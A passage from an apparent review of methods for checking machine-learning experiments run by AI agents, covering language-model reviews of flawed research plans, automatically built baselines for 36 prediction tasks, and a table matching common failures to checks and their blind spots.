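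Models often identified the relevant issue but accepted the flawed choice anyway because the plan described it in detail or because it was common practice. On a harder subset, two models did much better when told that one plan contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. It is therefore probably better to ask a reviewer specific questions, such as whether both methods were tuned over the same ranges, than to ask for a general opinion. Software can answer some of these questions by counting trials.

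These percentages are hard to apply to everyday plans. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a group of models found easy, which lowers the scores. Human reviewers also confirmed a real and consequential flaw in only an estimated 86% of the pairs, so some apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements. But the scores could also overstate performance on real plans, which may have several flaws at once and no clean copy for comparison.

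### Automatically built baselines

It is hard to tell from a baseline's description whether it is weak. Building another one gives more direct evidence. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 build baselines for 36 prediction tasks from leading science journals, each of which had a published deep-learning model.

The agent wrote one script per attempt, which could run for up to 30 minutes on ordinary processors, without pretrained models. A separate program scored its predictions on hidden test labels. The main measure compares the new baseline with the published model and with a trivial predictor, such as one that always gives the average value:

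share of gain recovered = (new baseline − trivial predictor) / (published model − trivial predictor)

Across the 36 tasks, the median share was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the typical baseline matched or beat the published model. Ellington and colleagues repeated each task five times, and 157 of the 180 attempts produced a score. Counting the failed attempts as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but leaves the median unchanged.

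A baseline can recover most of a published model's improvement over a trivial predictor and still differ from it in an important way. Suppose guessing gets 50% of film reviews right, a published model gets 94% and a new baseline gets 92%. The baseline has recovered 42 of the 44 points, or 95.5%, but the published model makes a quarter fewer errors (6% instead of 8%). The share recovered also depends on the trivial predictor, since a very poor one makes every serious model look close to the best.

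A low share does not prove that the published model is good, because the agent may have written a bad baseline. All six tasks with a share below 50% had at least one failed attempt, and all six used raw data such as genetic sequences or atomic coordinates instead of tables. Data leakage in the published study could also lower the share, because it would inflate the published score but not the baseline's.

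A high share has other possible explanations too. The baselines were not always simple, as 47 of the 157 scripts that produced scores used a neural-network library. For most tasks, the agent could read the published score in the documentation, which gave it a target. The papers or datasets may have been in Opus 5's training data. Ellington and colleagues compared the baselines with published numbers instead of rerunning the original models, so differences in data or software could favour either the baselines or the original models.

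The method is most useful for finding a neglected baseline. If the first agent reported 91% for a plain film-review classifier and a second agent quickly gets 92.5% from it, the reported benefit of augmentation is probably too large. The method can't replace an ablation, however, because a strong rival model does not show which part of the first agent's approach helped.

### Matching failures to checks

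| Failure | Check | Evidence | Remaining blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A setting has no effect | Change it and compare one batch | Inference from the dashcam bugs | The setting has an effect, but the wrong one |
| Part of the model is wired wrongly | Suite of single-batch checks | Gwardys: 78% of injected bugs found | Data preparation, metrics and most real bugs in two collections |
| The program misuses a common library | Rules learned from correct runs | Jiang and colleagues: 18 of 20 errors found | Project-specific settings, step counts and saved files |
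| Data, weights or updates are wrong | Comparison with a trusted program | Wen and colleagues at Amazon: 29 of 32 silent problems found first | New methods that have no reference |
| Evaluation code gives wrong scores | Rescore a known model, then trace the difference | Gu and colleagues: right component named first in 80% of cases | New datasets with no trusted score |
| Data leakage | Shuffled labels; an auditor with logs and code | Luo and colleagues: 80% accuracy, 22% false alarms | Small overlaps and near-duplicates |
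| Lucky seed | Rerun the winner with new seeds | Dodge and colleagues' measurements of seed noise | Quirks of the validation examples |
| Adaptive overfitting | One-bit feedback; rebuilding the model from a short prompt | Bertran and colleagues: all 38 blatant cases detected | Overstatements of a point or so |
| Misconfigured baseline | Count trials; have another agent build a baseline | Ellington and colleagues: median 95.5% of the gain recovered | Tasks on which the second agent also does badly |
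| Flawed plan | Review by a language model with specific questions | Ebadian and colleagues: 77.9% on pairs, 68.8% on separate ratings | Flaws that look like standard practice |
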